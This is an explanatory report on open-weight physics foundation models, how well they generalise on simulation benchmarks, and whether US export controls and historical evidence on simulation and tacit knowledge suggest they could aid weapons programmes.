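# General physics AI models, weapons-relevant simulation and the record of export controls

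## What is a physics foundation model, and how do export controls work?

A physics foundation model is a neural network that predicts how physical systems change over time, such as how a fluid flows or how heat spreads. Its developers train it on the output of conventional simulation programs, covering many kinds of system, so that other people can adapt it to a new one. Several developers have released such models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Simulation is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian uses, such as car design and weather forecasting, and military ones, such as weapons design. The United States and other governments have therefore at various times required a licence to export simulation programs and the powerful computers that run them.

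Open-weight physics models therefore raise a technical question and a legal one. The technical question is whether they provide uplift, meaning extra ability beyond what users already get from textbooks, public programs and commercial software. The legal question is whether any export rule would apply to them.

### Heat in a rod

A partial differential equation (PDE) is an equation for how a quantity such as pressure or heat changes over space and time. The usual first example is a metal rod. The textbook chapter *Solving partial differential equations* starts with one at 10 °C throughout, insulated everywhere except at one end, and then holds that end at 50 °C. The metal next to the hot end warms first, then the metal beyond it, until the whole rod is at 50 °C. The equation behind this is

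∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is distance along the rod and κ is a number for how quickly heat spreads through the material. The left side is the rate at which a point warms up. The right side depends on how far that point lies below the average of the points just beside it, so a cold spot between warm neighbours heats quickly and a spot level with its neighbours stays as it is. The equation alone does not fix an answer. One also has to specify the starting temperatures and what happens at each end.

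A simulation code is a conventional program that solves such equations numerically, step by step. It chops the rod into grid cells and time into short steps, then applies a simple rule at every grid point. In TU Delft's *Diffusion Equation*, part of an online engineering textbook, the rule is

new T = old T + r × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old T)

with r = κΔt/Δx², where Δt is the time step and Δx the width of a cell. Suppose r is 0.25. After one step the point next to the hot end has gone from 10 °C to 10 + 0.25 × (50 + 10 − 20) = 20 °C, and everything further along is still at 10. After two steps it is at 25 °C and the next point has reached 12.5. The program carries on like this until the rod settles. The working part of the TU Delft version is some fifteen lines of Python.

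This rule only works if the time step is no longer than Δx²/2κ, so finer detail takes much more computation. For a half-metre aluminium rod cut into 5 cm cells, the limit is about 15 seconds, so an hour of heating takes around 240 steps. With half-centimetre cells, the limit drops to 0.15 seconds. That means ten times as many points and a hundred times as many steps, or a thousand times the work for ten times the detail. In three dimensions, the same refinement would multiply the work by 100,000. When the program in the textbook chapter used a step just 10% over the limit, the temperatures came out in a saw-tooth pattern and then climbed much higher than they should have. Other methods tolerate longer steps, but they have to solve a large system of equations at each one.

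Most serious simulation codes use more elaborate schemes, such as the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces of almost any shape. The same core program can handle fluids, solids or electromagnetic fields once the user changes the inputs. Virtually every university with courses in computational science teaches these methods, according to *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories and several universities. The general technique is not secret, so any estimate of uplift has to take it as the baseline.

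### Training on the code's output

Engineers usually run a simulation more than once, changing the design each time, and an automated search may need thousands of runs. There has therefore long been interest in substitutes that need less computation. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) sorts these into simplified physics, cruder numerical methods and models fitted to examples of the simulation's output. An emulator, which belongs to the last group, is a neural network trained on simulation output to predict the result without solving the equations.

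*Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) describes the usual way to train a network to predict a simulation's next step. Researchers run a simulation code from many different starting states, save every step, and pair each state with the one that followed it. They then adjust the network's parameters until, given the first state of a pair, it produces something as close as possible to the second. To predict further ahead, they feed the network its own prediction and repeat. This repeated prediction is called a rollout. Errors build up during a rollout because each step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

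Köhler's thesis illustrates this with a small example in which the emulator is the rule for the rod, with r as its only adjustable number. If the training data come from a code that uses the same rule with r at 0.25, training recovers exactly 0.25. If they come from a code that solves the same equation by a different approximation, training gives a different value, roughly 0.21 by Köhler's formula when the data consist of temperature ripples about seven grid cells long. The emulator has fitted the code that produced its data, including that code's numerical errors.

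An emulator can sometimes be more accurate than the code it was trained on. Köhler's one-number emulator is closer to the exact solution than its training code is over a range of shorter ripples. Koehler and Thuerey proved that this can happen for three standard linear equations. They also found it in experiments with several kinds of neural network, some of which became more accurate than the code only after a number of rollout steps. They do not claim that the result is general. It depends on the equation, the flaws of the original code, the design of the network and how one measures error, and a code that is already accurate leaves little room for improvement. Emulators of this kind do generally require somebody to write and run a simulation code before there is anything to train on.

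### One model for many systems

An ordinary emulator covers one system, such as the flow of one fluid in one kind of channel. A physics foundation model is one emulator trained on many physical systems and meant to be adapted to new ones. The hope is that different equations describe enough of the same behavior, such as things spreading out or being carried along, that training on some will help with others. The model is normally adapted by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for one task. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) points out that fine-tuning needs examples from the new problem, and that if these are few or noisy, the model may give answers that look statistically reasonable but are physically impossible.

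*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes the General Physics Transformer, a model trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulated fluid flow and heat transfer. The data consist of more than 2.4 million snapshots in seven datasets. Three datasets came from The Well, a public collection of physics simulations, and the researchers made the other four, partly with the commercial simulation package COMSOL. The largest version of the model has 385 million parameters and the smallest about 9 million, both far fewer than a leading language model has. The researchers trained each version on four data-centre processors.

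The user gives this model no equation, only four successive snapshots of a system. The network estimates how fast each quantity is changing, and a conventional numerical step then moves the system forward, much as in the rod example. According to Wiesner and colleagues, a numerical solver must generate the four snapshots, so the user still needs a simulation code. The model also works only in two dimensions, on a fixed grid of 256 by 128 points. The researchers write that neither their model nor its rivals are capable of "high-fidelity predictions, let alone replacing numerical solvers".

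*Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (de Carvalho and Malossi, 2025) presents a model that is trained once on varied datasets and then applied to new physical regimes without being redesigned.

Choi and colleagues think researchers use the term "foundation model" too freely, often without showing that a model can handle new kinds of physics, new shapes or new boundary conditions. They define a physics foundation model as a data-driven model, trained on a broad range of physical systems, that generalises widely across problems and conditions without structural changes or retraining from scratch, and that serves as a reusable base. They leave open whether any existing model qualifies. Their criticism is fair, and it is useful for policy because an official who reads "foundation model" may picture something far more general than what exists.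 But a model that falls short of the definition can still matter for export control, because it can be useful to somebody with a narrow purpose and the data to fine-tune it.

The weights of a neural network are the numbers set during training, and they can be stored in a file. At four bytes each, 385 million weights would take up about 1.5 gigabytes. A developer who keeps the file private and sells access to the model can refuse customers or cut them off, but loses that control by releasing the weights openly for download. Anyone with a copy can then fine-tune the model without telling anyone.

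### Lists, destinations and licences

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain things abroad without a government licence. The United States controls exports mainly through two sets of regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs, apply to military items on the US Munitions List. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to dual-use goods, software and technology (roughly, technical know-how). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR and maintains the Commerce Control List. Many entries on that list follow lists agreed by groups of exporting countries, notably in the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods.

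Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the broad category, and the letter after it gives the type of item. In 4A004, for example, the 4 means computers and the A means equipment. The letter D would mean software, and E would mean technology.

Rifle sights illustrate how the parts of the export control system fit together. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online text as of August 2026, lists telescopic sights under the number 0A504. The entry gives the reasons for control, including crime control, and matches each with a column in a separate chart of countries. An exporter looks up the destination in that column to see whether the sale needs a licence, then checks for exceptions, such as one for shipments of lenses worth up to $500. The mount that fixes the sight to the rifle has no entry of its own. It falls under EAR99,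 the label for items that are subject to the EAR but not named in any list entry. These items usually need no licence. Sights with more advanced night-vision tubes come under the ITAR instead of the Commerce list.

Two further kinds of control cover even EAR99 items, which the list alone would let an exporter send to almost anyone. End-user controls restrict sales to particular buyers, whatever the item. The best known is the Entity List, to which BIS has added, for example, the Chinese AI chip company Cambricon. End-use controls depend on what the item will be used for. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains in an analysis written under the Biden administration that the EAR require a licence for any item if the exporter knows it will help develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. These controls, which lawyers call "catch-all"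 controls, date from the early 1990s and were aimed at widely available products that could not sensibly be listed.

Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on the meaning of "knowledge", which the EAR defines to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. An exporter who deliberately avoids finding out cannot use ignorance as a defence. BIS can also tell a company, in writing or orally, that a particular transaction carries a risk of a forbidden use, and after that the company needs a licence even for an unlisted item.

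Related rules apply to people instead of products. American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support the same weapons programmes anywhere in the world. According to CSET, this holds even when the software involved is foreign, open source or otherwise uncontrolled, because the rules regulate the person's help, not the release of the software. Under the ITAR's similar controls on "defense services", an American needs authorisation to help a foreign person develop, produce or use an item on the Munitions List, whatever tools the American uses.

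CSET's analysts suggest that, for AI, the government may already hold many of the powers it needs. They acknowledge that the rules do not cover work on an unlisted application by someone who neither knows of a weapons purpose nor has heard from BIS about one. The rules also do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or activity wholly inside the United States among Americans. For open weights, the knowledge test looks like the hard part, because it suits a seller who can ask a buyer what the product is for, and a public download page has no buyer to ask.

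### Exports that never cross a border

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) explain that a conversation can count as a release, as can a look at equipment that reveals how it works. The employer needs a licence only if sending the same material to that country would require one. US permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees, are exempt.

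The rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. An American firm may therefore be free to let a foreign engineer use a controlled program at work but need a licence before showing that engineer its source code. BIS attaches conditions to the licences it grants, including a yearly report on the person's immigration and job status and a written promise from the person not to pass the material on.

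The ITAR apply a similar but broader rule to technical data about military items. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under the ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person receiving the data holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A researcher born in one country and naturalised in another can therefore need a licence under the ITAR but not under the EAR. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that most campus research involves no deemed export, because the information is not controlled or falls under an exclusion, mainly the one for research that scientists ordinarily publish.

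## How well do these models work on physics they were not trained on?

Developers of physics foundation models usually test them on new runs of the same kinds of simulation used in training. A few research groups have also tested the models on systems missing from the training data. The models were considerably less accurate on those systems, and in several tests pretraining on other physics helped little or made the predictions worse.

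### Many systems in one network

Developers put simulations of different systems into a common format so that they can train one network on all of them. For the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT), Wiesner and colleagues represent every system as a grid of five quantities (pressure, density, temperature and velocity in two directions) and enter zeros for any quantity a simulation lacks. They rescale each dataset separately, so that flow through microscopic pores and flow in a large convection cell produce numbers of similar size. They also vary the interval between frames, so one step may represent milliseconds in one example and minutes in another. The frames are the network's only source of information about which physics applies. Errors were highest when the researchers supplied a single frame, which does not show how the system is changing.

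Developers mostly train for accuracy on the next frame, but users generally want many frames, and errors compound over a rollout. As a simple illustration, suppose each step adds a fresh error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After n steps the total is

ε × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

If a model adds an error of 1% at each step (ε = 1%) and earlier errors don't grow (g = 1), the total error after ten steps is 10%. If earlier errors grow by 20% at each step (g = 1.2), the total is 26% after ten steps and about 390% after 24.

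Real networks are less regular than this, but their errors also grow at widely varying rates. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the average error over ten steps with the error on the first step for five families of model. The ratio averaged 2.1 for Poseidon (2024) and 9.1 for MORPH (2025), though Poseidon had the largest first-step errors of the five. Across all the tests, a model's first-step accuracy was almost unrelated to how fast its errors grew (correlation 0.04).

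### Scores on The Well

The Well, the public collection that supplied part of GPhyT's training data, has become a common test. It holds about 15 terabytes of simulated fluids, sound waves, biological systems and astrophysical gas, and a tenth of the runs in each dataset are for testing only. The standard score, VRMSE, is the typical size of the error divided by the typical variation of the true field:

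VRMSE = √(mean of (prediction − truth)² ÷ variance of truth)

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting the field's average value at every grid point scores 1, so a model that scores above 1 does worse than predicting the average.

Nguyen, Koneru and colleagues (2025) describe PhysiX, a model with 4.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the largest GPhyT. They started from Cosmos, a model that the chip company Nvidia had trained on ordinary video, and trained it further on eight datasets from The Well, which took 24 hours on eight data-centre processors. PhysiX converts each frame into a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model does with text, and predicts the next token. A smaller network then corrects the rounding errors from this conversion. In predicting the next frame, PhysiX beat all four earlier networks it was compared with on five of the eight datasets,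 although each of those networks specialised in a single dataset. Over longer runs it did better on 18 of 21 measurements. For sound waves in a maze, though, its score over frames 27 to 56 was 2.19, worse than the earlier network's 1.34 and much worse than predicting the average.

Soares and colleagues at IBM Research trained PDE-FM on twelve datasets from The Well, some of them three-dimensional. Their paper, *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains*, reports an average VRMSE of 0.165, 46% lower than the 0.304 of the best earlier network. The table gives the next-frame scores for the eight datasets that PhysiX and PDE-FM have in common.

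| System | Best earlier network | PhysiX | PDE-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear flow (fluid layers sliding past each other) | 0.808 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Convection between hot and cold plates | 0.657 | 0.147 | 0.042 |
| Chemical pattern formation | 0.137 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Self-propelled particles in a fluid | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.197 |
| Elastic, polymer-like fluid | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.520 |
| Turbulent mixing of hot and cold gas | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.232 |
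| Sound waves in a maze | 0.015 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
| Sound waves in a layered medium | 0.0005 | 0.018 | 0.041 |

The results are very uneven. For sound in a layered medium, an older network had an error about 90 times smaller than PDE-FM's. PDE-FM's lead over the runner-up, an older image-style network called CNextU-net, comes entirely from shear flow and convection, where CNextU-net had errors of 0.81 and 0.67, not much better than predicting the average. On the other nine datasets with scores for both, the published errors average about 0.17 for PDE-FM and 0.15 for CNextU-net, so CNextU-net is slightly ahead.

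The older scores are also somewhat doubtful. Soares and colleagues copied them from earlier papers without rerunning the networks. Nguyen and colleagues mention that The Well's creators had reported trouble reproducing some of these baselines and planned to update them. If better-tuned versions did well on shear flow and convection, much of the 46% would disappear.

The GPhyT results use a different mix of data and a squared error, so they are not directly comparable with these. On the GPhyT test set, the next-best model had seven times GPhyT's squared error, or about 2.6 times the error in ordinary units. A UNet, a standard image-processing network with no features specific to physics, beat two of the three specialised physics models in the comparison.

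Walrus is a 2025 model from Polymathic AI, the research group behind The Well. *Kastor* (Couairon, Jacq and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the strongest physics foundation model so far. It takes six frames as input and has forty layers. Its developers shift each input by a few random pixels before processing and shift it back afterwards, which reduces the grid-like marks that such networks tend to leave on long runs.

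Couairon and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned Walrus separately on ten two-dimensional datasets from The Well. Their version, Kastor, had forecast errors 42.9% lower on average than a model they fine-tuned with Walrus's own recipe. That comparison slightly favors Kastor, because the model they trained with that recipe did worse than Walrus's published scores on most of the datasets. Kastor beat the published scores on eight of the ten.

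One change in Kastor was to take fewer, longer steps. The model usually predicts every fourth frame, and a second, smaller network fills in the three between, so errors compound over fewer steps. This helped on eight of the ten datasets, although predicting one frame at a time was often still better for short forecasts. Some runs still drifted into unphysical behavior, and Kastor, like GPhyT, needs a conventional solver to supply its opening frames.

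### Systems missing from the training data

All of those scores are for systems on which the developers had trained or fine-tuned the models. Wiesner and colleagues also tested GPhyT, without fine-tuning, on systems absent from its training data. Some had familiar physics but new boundary conditions. Two were entirely new to the model, supersonic flow around an obstacle and a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas. Over 24 steps GPhyT did better than every rival, and it was the only model whose error stayed below that of simply predicting the average. That is notable for a network given only four frames, but the standard is low. Errors on the two new systems started out considerably higher than on familiar ones, and the researchers claim only that the predictions look physically plausible. The rival physics models were also at a disadvantage, because their developers meant them to be fine-tuned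 for each new problem.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned PhysiX on two new datasets from The Well, each with about a tenth as much training as the original model. They compared a version pretrained on physics with one that started directly from Nvidia's video model. On a dataset of compressible gas, the two had identical errors on the first frame (0.105) and over frames 2 to 8 (0.188). Over frames 27 to 56, the errors were 0.642 and 0.658 respectively. On the other dataset, a variant of the sound-scattering problem, the two differed by 2% to 8%. Both versions did far better than the earlier networks over long runs, but physics pretraining added very little to the video model. The test may somewhat understate the value of physics training, because both versions used a tokenizer that the researchers had trained on physics data.

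Chu and colleagues at Ohio State University and Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the most systematic test. It covers GPhyT, Poseidon, MORPH and two older families, DPOT and MPP, but not PhysiX, PDE-FM or Walrus. The researchers trained every model on the same simulations of eight equations, then changed either how complicated the starting state was or how much time passed between frames. For the time test, they saved about 100 closely spaced frames from each simulation and used every second, third or fourth frame for training. At test time they also used every frame and every fifth frame, which changed the time between frames but not the underlying simulation.

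Average error nearly doubled at unfamiliar speeds, from 0.225 under the training conditions to 0.428. For the wave equation it rose about ninefold. Unfamiliar starting states raised the average error much less, to 0.287. Weighting the training mixture towards complicated examples instead of simple ones reduced the error at unfamiliar speeds only from 0.436 to 0.424.

They also compared medium-sized models with and without pretraining. The pretrained version was worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of model and equation (37.5%), and pretraining increased error by 2.3% on average. It reduced Poseidon's error on a decaying fluid flow by 38%, but tripled its error on the Fisher–KPP equation, which can describe a spreading population. Larger models were often better, but a quarter of the medium and large versions did worse than the small version of the same model.

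Some of these percentages sound worse than they are, because errors on a few equations, including Fisher–KPP, were tiny to begin with. The tests also used small grids of 64 by 64 points and simple repeating boundaries, and newer models might do better. But the conditions were mild in one important respect, because the models had already trained on examples of every equation in the test, and a change of playback speed is a much smaller departure than a new kind of physics.

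In *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations*, researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany tried to reduce the number of solved examples that fine-tuning requires. They took a small version of Poseidon, with 21 million parameters, and adapted it to the Poisson equation, which describes steady states in electrostatics and heat conduction. Poseidon was originally trained on moving fluids, which behave quite differently. The researchers penalised the network according to how badly its output violated the equation, instead of supplying solutions. They report accuracy competitive with ordinary fine-tuning, and training took 37 minutes on one processor. When they had only a few solved examples, combining both methods gave the best results on unusual inputs.

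However, the unusual inputs were not entirely new to the network, because the combined training had included inputs of the same types without their solutions. The method also works only if the user can write down the correct equation. For a problem this simple, a user who can do that could solve it with a conventional code, as the researchers did to produce their reference answers. They chose the Poisson equation as a proof of concept, and a harder problem, for which solved examples are difficult to produce, would be a better test of the method's value.

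### Comparisons with conventional codes

The published comparisons for GPhyT, PhysiX and PDE-FM only compare them with other networks. Whether a network is worth using depends on how it compares with a conventional code, and researchers have often made that comparison badly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

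One common mistake was to time the network against the very accurate simulation that had produced its training data. A conventional code can also run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. In the heated rod example, a grid ten times finer took a thousand times the work. A network only as accurate as the coarse grid could therefore seem a thousand times faster than the code, when the code on the coarse grid would have matched its speed and accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim's rule is to compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time. The other mistake was to compare the network with a slow conventional method when experts in that equation would have used a much faster one.

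The two researchers then repeated ten of the comparisons with better conventional methods. In nine, the better method was at least 100 times faster than the original one, and in seven it outperformed the network. They also suspect that negative results go unpublished, since only four of the 82 papers reported that the network performed worse than the conventional method.

This is strong evidence against the headline speed-ups of that period, but it does not show that networks never outperform conventional solvers. They kept their lead in three of the ten repeats, and McGreivy and Hakim judged 14 of the 76 comparisons fair. Koehler and Thuerey also found that an emulator can be more accurate than the code it learned from. The review covers only fluid-related equations and predates GPhyT, PhysiX, PDE-FM and Walrus. But the papers on the first three do not meet its standard, because they do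 not test whether a coarse conventional run could match the model in the same time. Any such test would also need to include the computing time used to produce the training data and train the network, which speed comparisons usually leave out.

Engineers validate a simulation for a particular purpose by comparing it with measurements. The scores above compare a network with the output of a simulation code, so they don't measure how well either one matches a real experiment. Even a fair win on a benchmark would therefore not validate a network's engineering predictions.

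An average can also hide the errors that matter most to an engineer. Wiesner and colleagues report median errors because every model they tested occasionally made severe mispredictions, which would have dominated the mean. Couairon and colleagues point out that a network can improve its score on this kind of measure by increasingly blurring out detail as a forecast becomes less certain. They also consider VRMSE unsuitable for averaging across datasets, because scores can differ by several orders of magnitude.

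Users of a conventional code can routinely check a result by refining the grid and running the code again to see whether the answer changes. A network with a fixed grid, such as GPhyT, has no equivalent setting. Kastor can produce several possible forecasts from the same starting frames, and the spread between them gives some indication of uncertainty, but its developers say this spread still needs better calibration. Wiesner and colleagues think practical engineering will require improvements of "orders of magnitude" in both accuracy and stability.

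### Licences and statements about misuse

Outside researchers have built on the trained weights of some of these models. Couairon and colleagues built Kastor from Walrus's weights, and the Fraunhofer group started from Poseidon's. Nguyen and colleagues have published PhysiX's code and promise to release the trained model too. They list the licences of the materials they used, Apache 2.0 for Cosmos and BSD 3-Clause for The Well, but don't specify one for PhysiX itself. Those two licences are standard open-source licences that let anyone use, modify and redistribute the material for any purpose, including commercially, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Wiesner and colleagues link to a public code repository but don't name a licence in their paper, and Soares and colleagues mention neither a release nor a licence.

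The papers contain almost nothing about misuse. Wiesner and colleagues write in their impact statement that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Nguyen and colleagues devote an appendix to PhysiX's limitations, such as its restriction to two dimensions and its need for fine-tuning on new physics, but neither they nor Soares and colleagues discuss harmful uses. Because none of the three groups assesses dual-use risk, outsiders have to judge any potential for misuse mainly from the benchmark results.

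## Could a general physics model make weapons-relevant simulation easier?

How much a physics foundation model could help a weapons programme depends on how much simulation contributes to one. Much of the detail is secret, but American officials and a few scholars have described simulation's role in general terms since the 1990s. They broadly agree that it helps most where a country already has experienced designers and results from real tests.

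### What officials have said about simulation

The fullest public account is *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that the US Commerce and Defense departments sponsored while reconsidering controls on powerful computers. In about three months, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart reviewed about 700 Defense Department uses of such computers and sorted them into nuclear weapons programmes, cryptology (making and breaking codes), the design of advanced conventional weapons, and military operations such as weather forecasting and surveillance. Most of the programmes could run on computers far less powerful than those that governments could realistically keep from other countries.

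Goodman and colleagues wrote that the common belief that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power "is not and never was true". The designers of the first weapons had only mechanical calculators. Data from nuclear tests mattered more than computers, because later designs relied on models fitted partly to those data. Export controls on computers would therefore make no fundamental difference to whether terrorist groups, or states without nuclear weapons, acquired them. Controls could still slow nuclear-armed countries that wanted better weapons and reduce their confidence in their existing stockpiles.

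By 1995 the design of conventional weapons had become a mainstay of military computing, but computing was often not the main obstacle to it. Engineers had designed one American stealth aircraft on a mainframe that was far from the most powerful available, and senior Lockheed scientists estimated that a machine more than 200 times weaker would have been barely enough. Goodman and colleagues thought that a country trying to build a similar aircraft would have much more trouble with advanced materials than with computing. They found exceptions, and judged that engineers could not have designed the F-22 fighter without high-performance computers. They also noted that projects often buy the fastest machine to save money, because expensive staff and facilities stand idle during long runs.

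These findings have some weaknesses. The researchers could interview only a small fraction of the project teams, and they found that scientists struggled to name the least powerful computer that would be adequate, because they always wanted a faster one. GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, issued two reports on the subject in September 1998. According to one of them, *Export Controls*, the Stanford researchers did not assess whether the countries of concern could use such computers for military purposes. Their principal author replied that the government's data were insufficient.

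A 1998 follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set three conditions that an application had to meet to justify export controls. It had to be extremely important to national security, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and the lack of a controllable computer had to be a severe handicap. The researchers found plenty of military applications, but it was becoming difficult to find any that strongly met all three conditions. When it announced the study, the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, highlighted the growing ability to link smaller machines to work on large problems.

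GAO's *Export Controls* (September 1998) summarises an assessment of particular countries by the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The department concluded that the effect of a powerful computer depended on how complex a weapon a country wanted and, more importantly, on whether it had good and relevant test data. It expected the greatest potential effect in China, particularly if all nuclear testing were banned. India and Pakistan might be able to make better use of powerful computers than before, because they had collected data from their tests in May 1998. Russia would gain less because it had a long history of testing. A state just starting out would probably manage only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

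Officials told GAO that, outside the nuclear field, they had no information on how specific countries would use powerful computers for missiles or for chemical, biological and conventional weapons. The Commerce Department argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that access to them would not by itself improve a country's military industry, while the Defense Department called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare. GAO sided with Defense and noted that Commerce, when asked for its research, could cite only the 1995 Stanford study.

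A year later the White House told Congress that computers of every speed served virtually all military applications, so no computer was slow enough to be militarily harmless. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) criticised the White House for not assessing how foreign military use of the newly decontrolled machines would affect American security. The White House had also observed that users tend to buy the fastest machine they can afford, so the computer running an application may be much more powerful than the application requires. That makes it hard to infer from a programme's equipment how much the programme would suffer without that equipment.

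### Simulation without testing

The United States has relied heavily on simulation since it stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes how the laboratories had to keep existing weapons reliable while moving away from the Cold War practice of continually designing, building and testing new ones. The computing arm of the resulting stockpile stewardship programme, the Advanced Simulation and Computing Program, combines modern simulation codes with very powerful computers. Its planning documents describe it as a cornerstone of the annual assessment of the stockpile. They also list records of past nuclear tests, new non-nuclear experiments and inspections of the weapons as bases for the assessment.

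*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) recounts Senator John Glenn's 1989 warning that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. Glenn and others feared that governments such as Iraq's or North Korea's would use computers in place of physical tests. The American experience offers only limited support for this fear. American laboratories can use simulation this way because they have decades of test results to check and correct it against, which a country that has never tested lacks.

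### The case for concern

Nobody in these debates had a physics foundation model in mind, but the arguments apply to one fairly easily. An emulator may need much less computing than a conventional code, and it may also need less expertise, because a user does not have to choose a numerical method or write a program. Anyone with open weights can adapt them to systems that the developers never considered. If all of this held in practice, people without a skilled team or a large computer could run simulations that now require both.

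Under a weaker version of this argument, a model could add risk without making anything newly possible. Goodman and colleagues observed that export controls also serve American interests when they make rivals spend more money, effort and time to get the same result. On that view, a tool that saved a foreign programme a year would matter. People can therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about its risk, because some ask whether it makes a weapon possible and others ask whether it makes one quicker to develop.

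### How much computing an emulator saves

The saving depends on how many simulations the user wants. Suppose an engineering firm is trying to improve the shape of a water pump, and one run of its simulation code takes ten hours. To train an emulator it needs 200 runs as examples and 100 hours of training, or 2,100 hours altogether. After that, predictions take seconds. If the firm wants to compare 5,000 shapes, the code alone would take 50,000 hours, and the emulator saves about 96% of that. If it wants to compare 50 shapes, the code takes 500 hours and the emulator is a waste of time. Ignoring the emulator's own running time, it pays off when

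M > N + T ÷ C

where M is the number of designs, N the number of runs used as training examples, T the training time and C the time for one run of the code. For the pump, the threshold is 200 + 100 ÷ 10 = 210 designs.

A pretrained model is supposed to reduce N, although pretraining helped little or not at all in several of the tests described earlier. If it cut the examples from 200 to 50, the threshold would fall from 210 designs to 60, which would be useful to a firm with about 100 shapes to compare. The firm with 5,000 shapes would save another 1,500 of the original 50,000 hours, since an emulator trained from scratch would already have saved most of them. The uplift from released weights should therefore be measured by comparing a pretrained emulator with one that users could train themselves. The gain from replacing a conventional code with an emulator is usually much larger, but anyone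 who has the code and enough examples can get it without the weights.

Most of the military programmes in the 1995 review ran on machines that are slow by today's standards. Computing power is already a small obstacle to tasks of that kind, so simulation that needs less of it would help little. It would matter more to a programme that compares thousands of designs or works at the limit of its computers, and such programmes generally have plenty of money and staff.

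### Skill and tacit knowledge

Whether an emulator can replace expertise depends on what kind of knowledge the experts have. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store in a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, such as a technician's feel for when a procedure is going wrong. People mostly learn it by working with someone who has it.

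MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense. A country that wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original invention. More recently, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

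MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, expected producing the nuclear material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

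*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal that gives the author's own views, collects other examples. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 and gave its designers all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints from China in 1982, but they seem to have done little to speed up its programme. American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. Between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests were done to check the simulation codes rather than to try out a particular weapon.

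The Livermore example is ambiguous because the new laboratory was deliberately trying designs and materials quite different from those of Los Alamos, and experienced designers might also have failed. But the general pattern in Dennis's cases is fairly consistent. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet both still had to redevelop much of the skill themselves.

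### Limits of the tacit-knowledge argument

Dennis does not think a lack of tacit knowledge would stop a determined state. Its programme would probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, giving other governments time to notice and respond. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, newcomers also know that a weapon is possible. All the major cases ended with a working weapon, so the history is better evidence that lacking tacit knowledge delays a weapon than that it prevents one.

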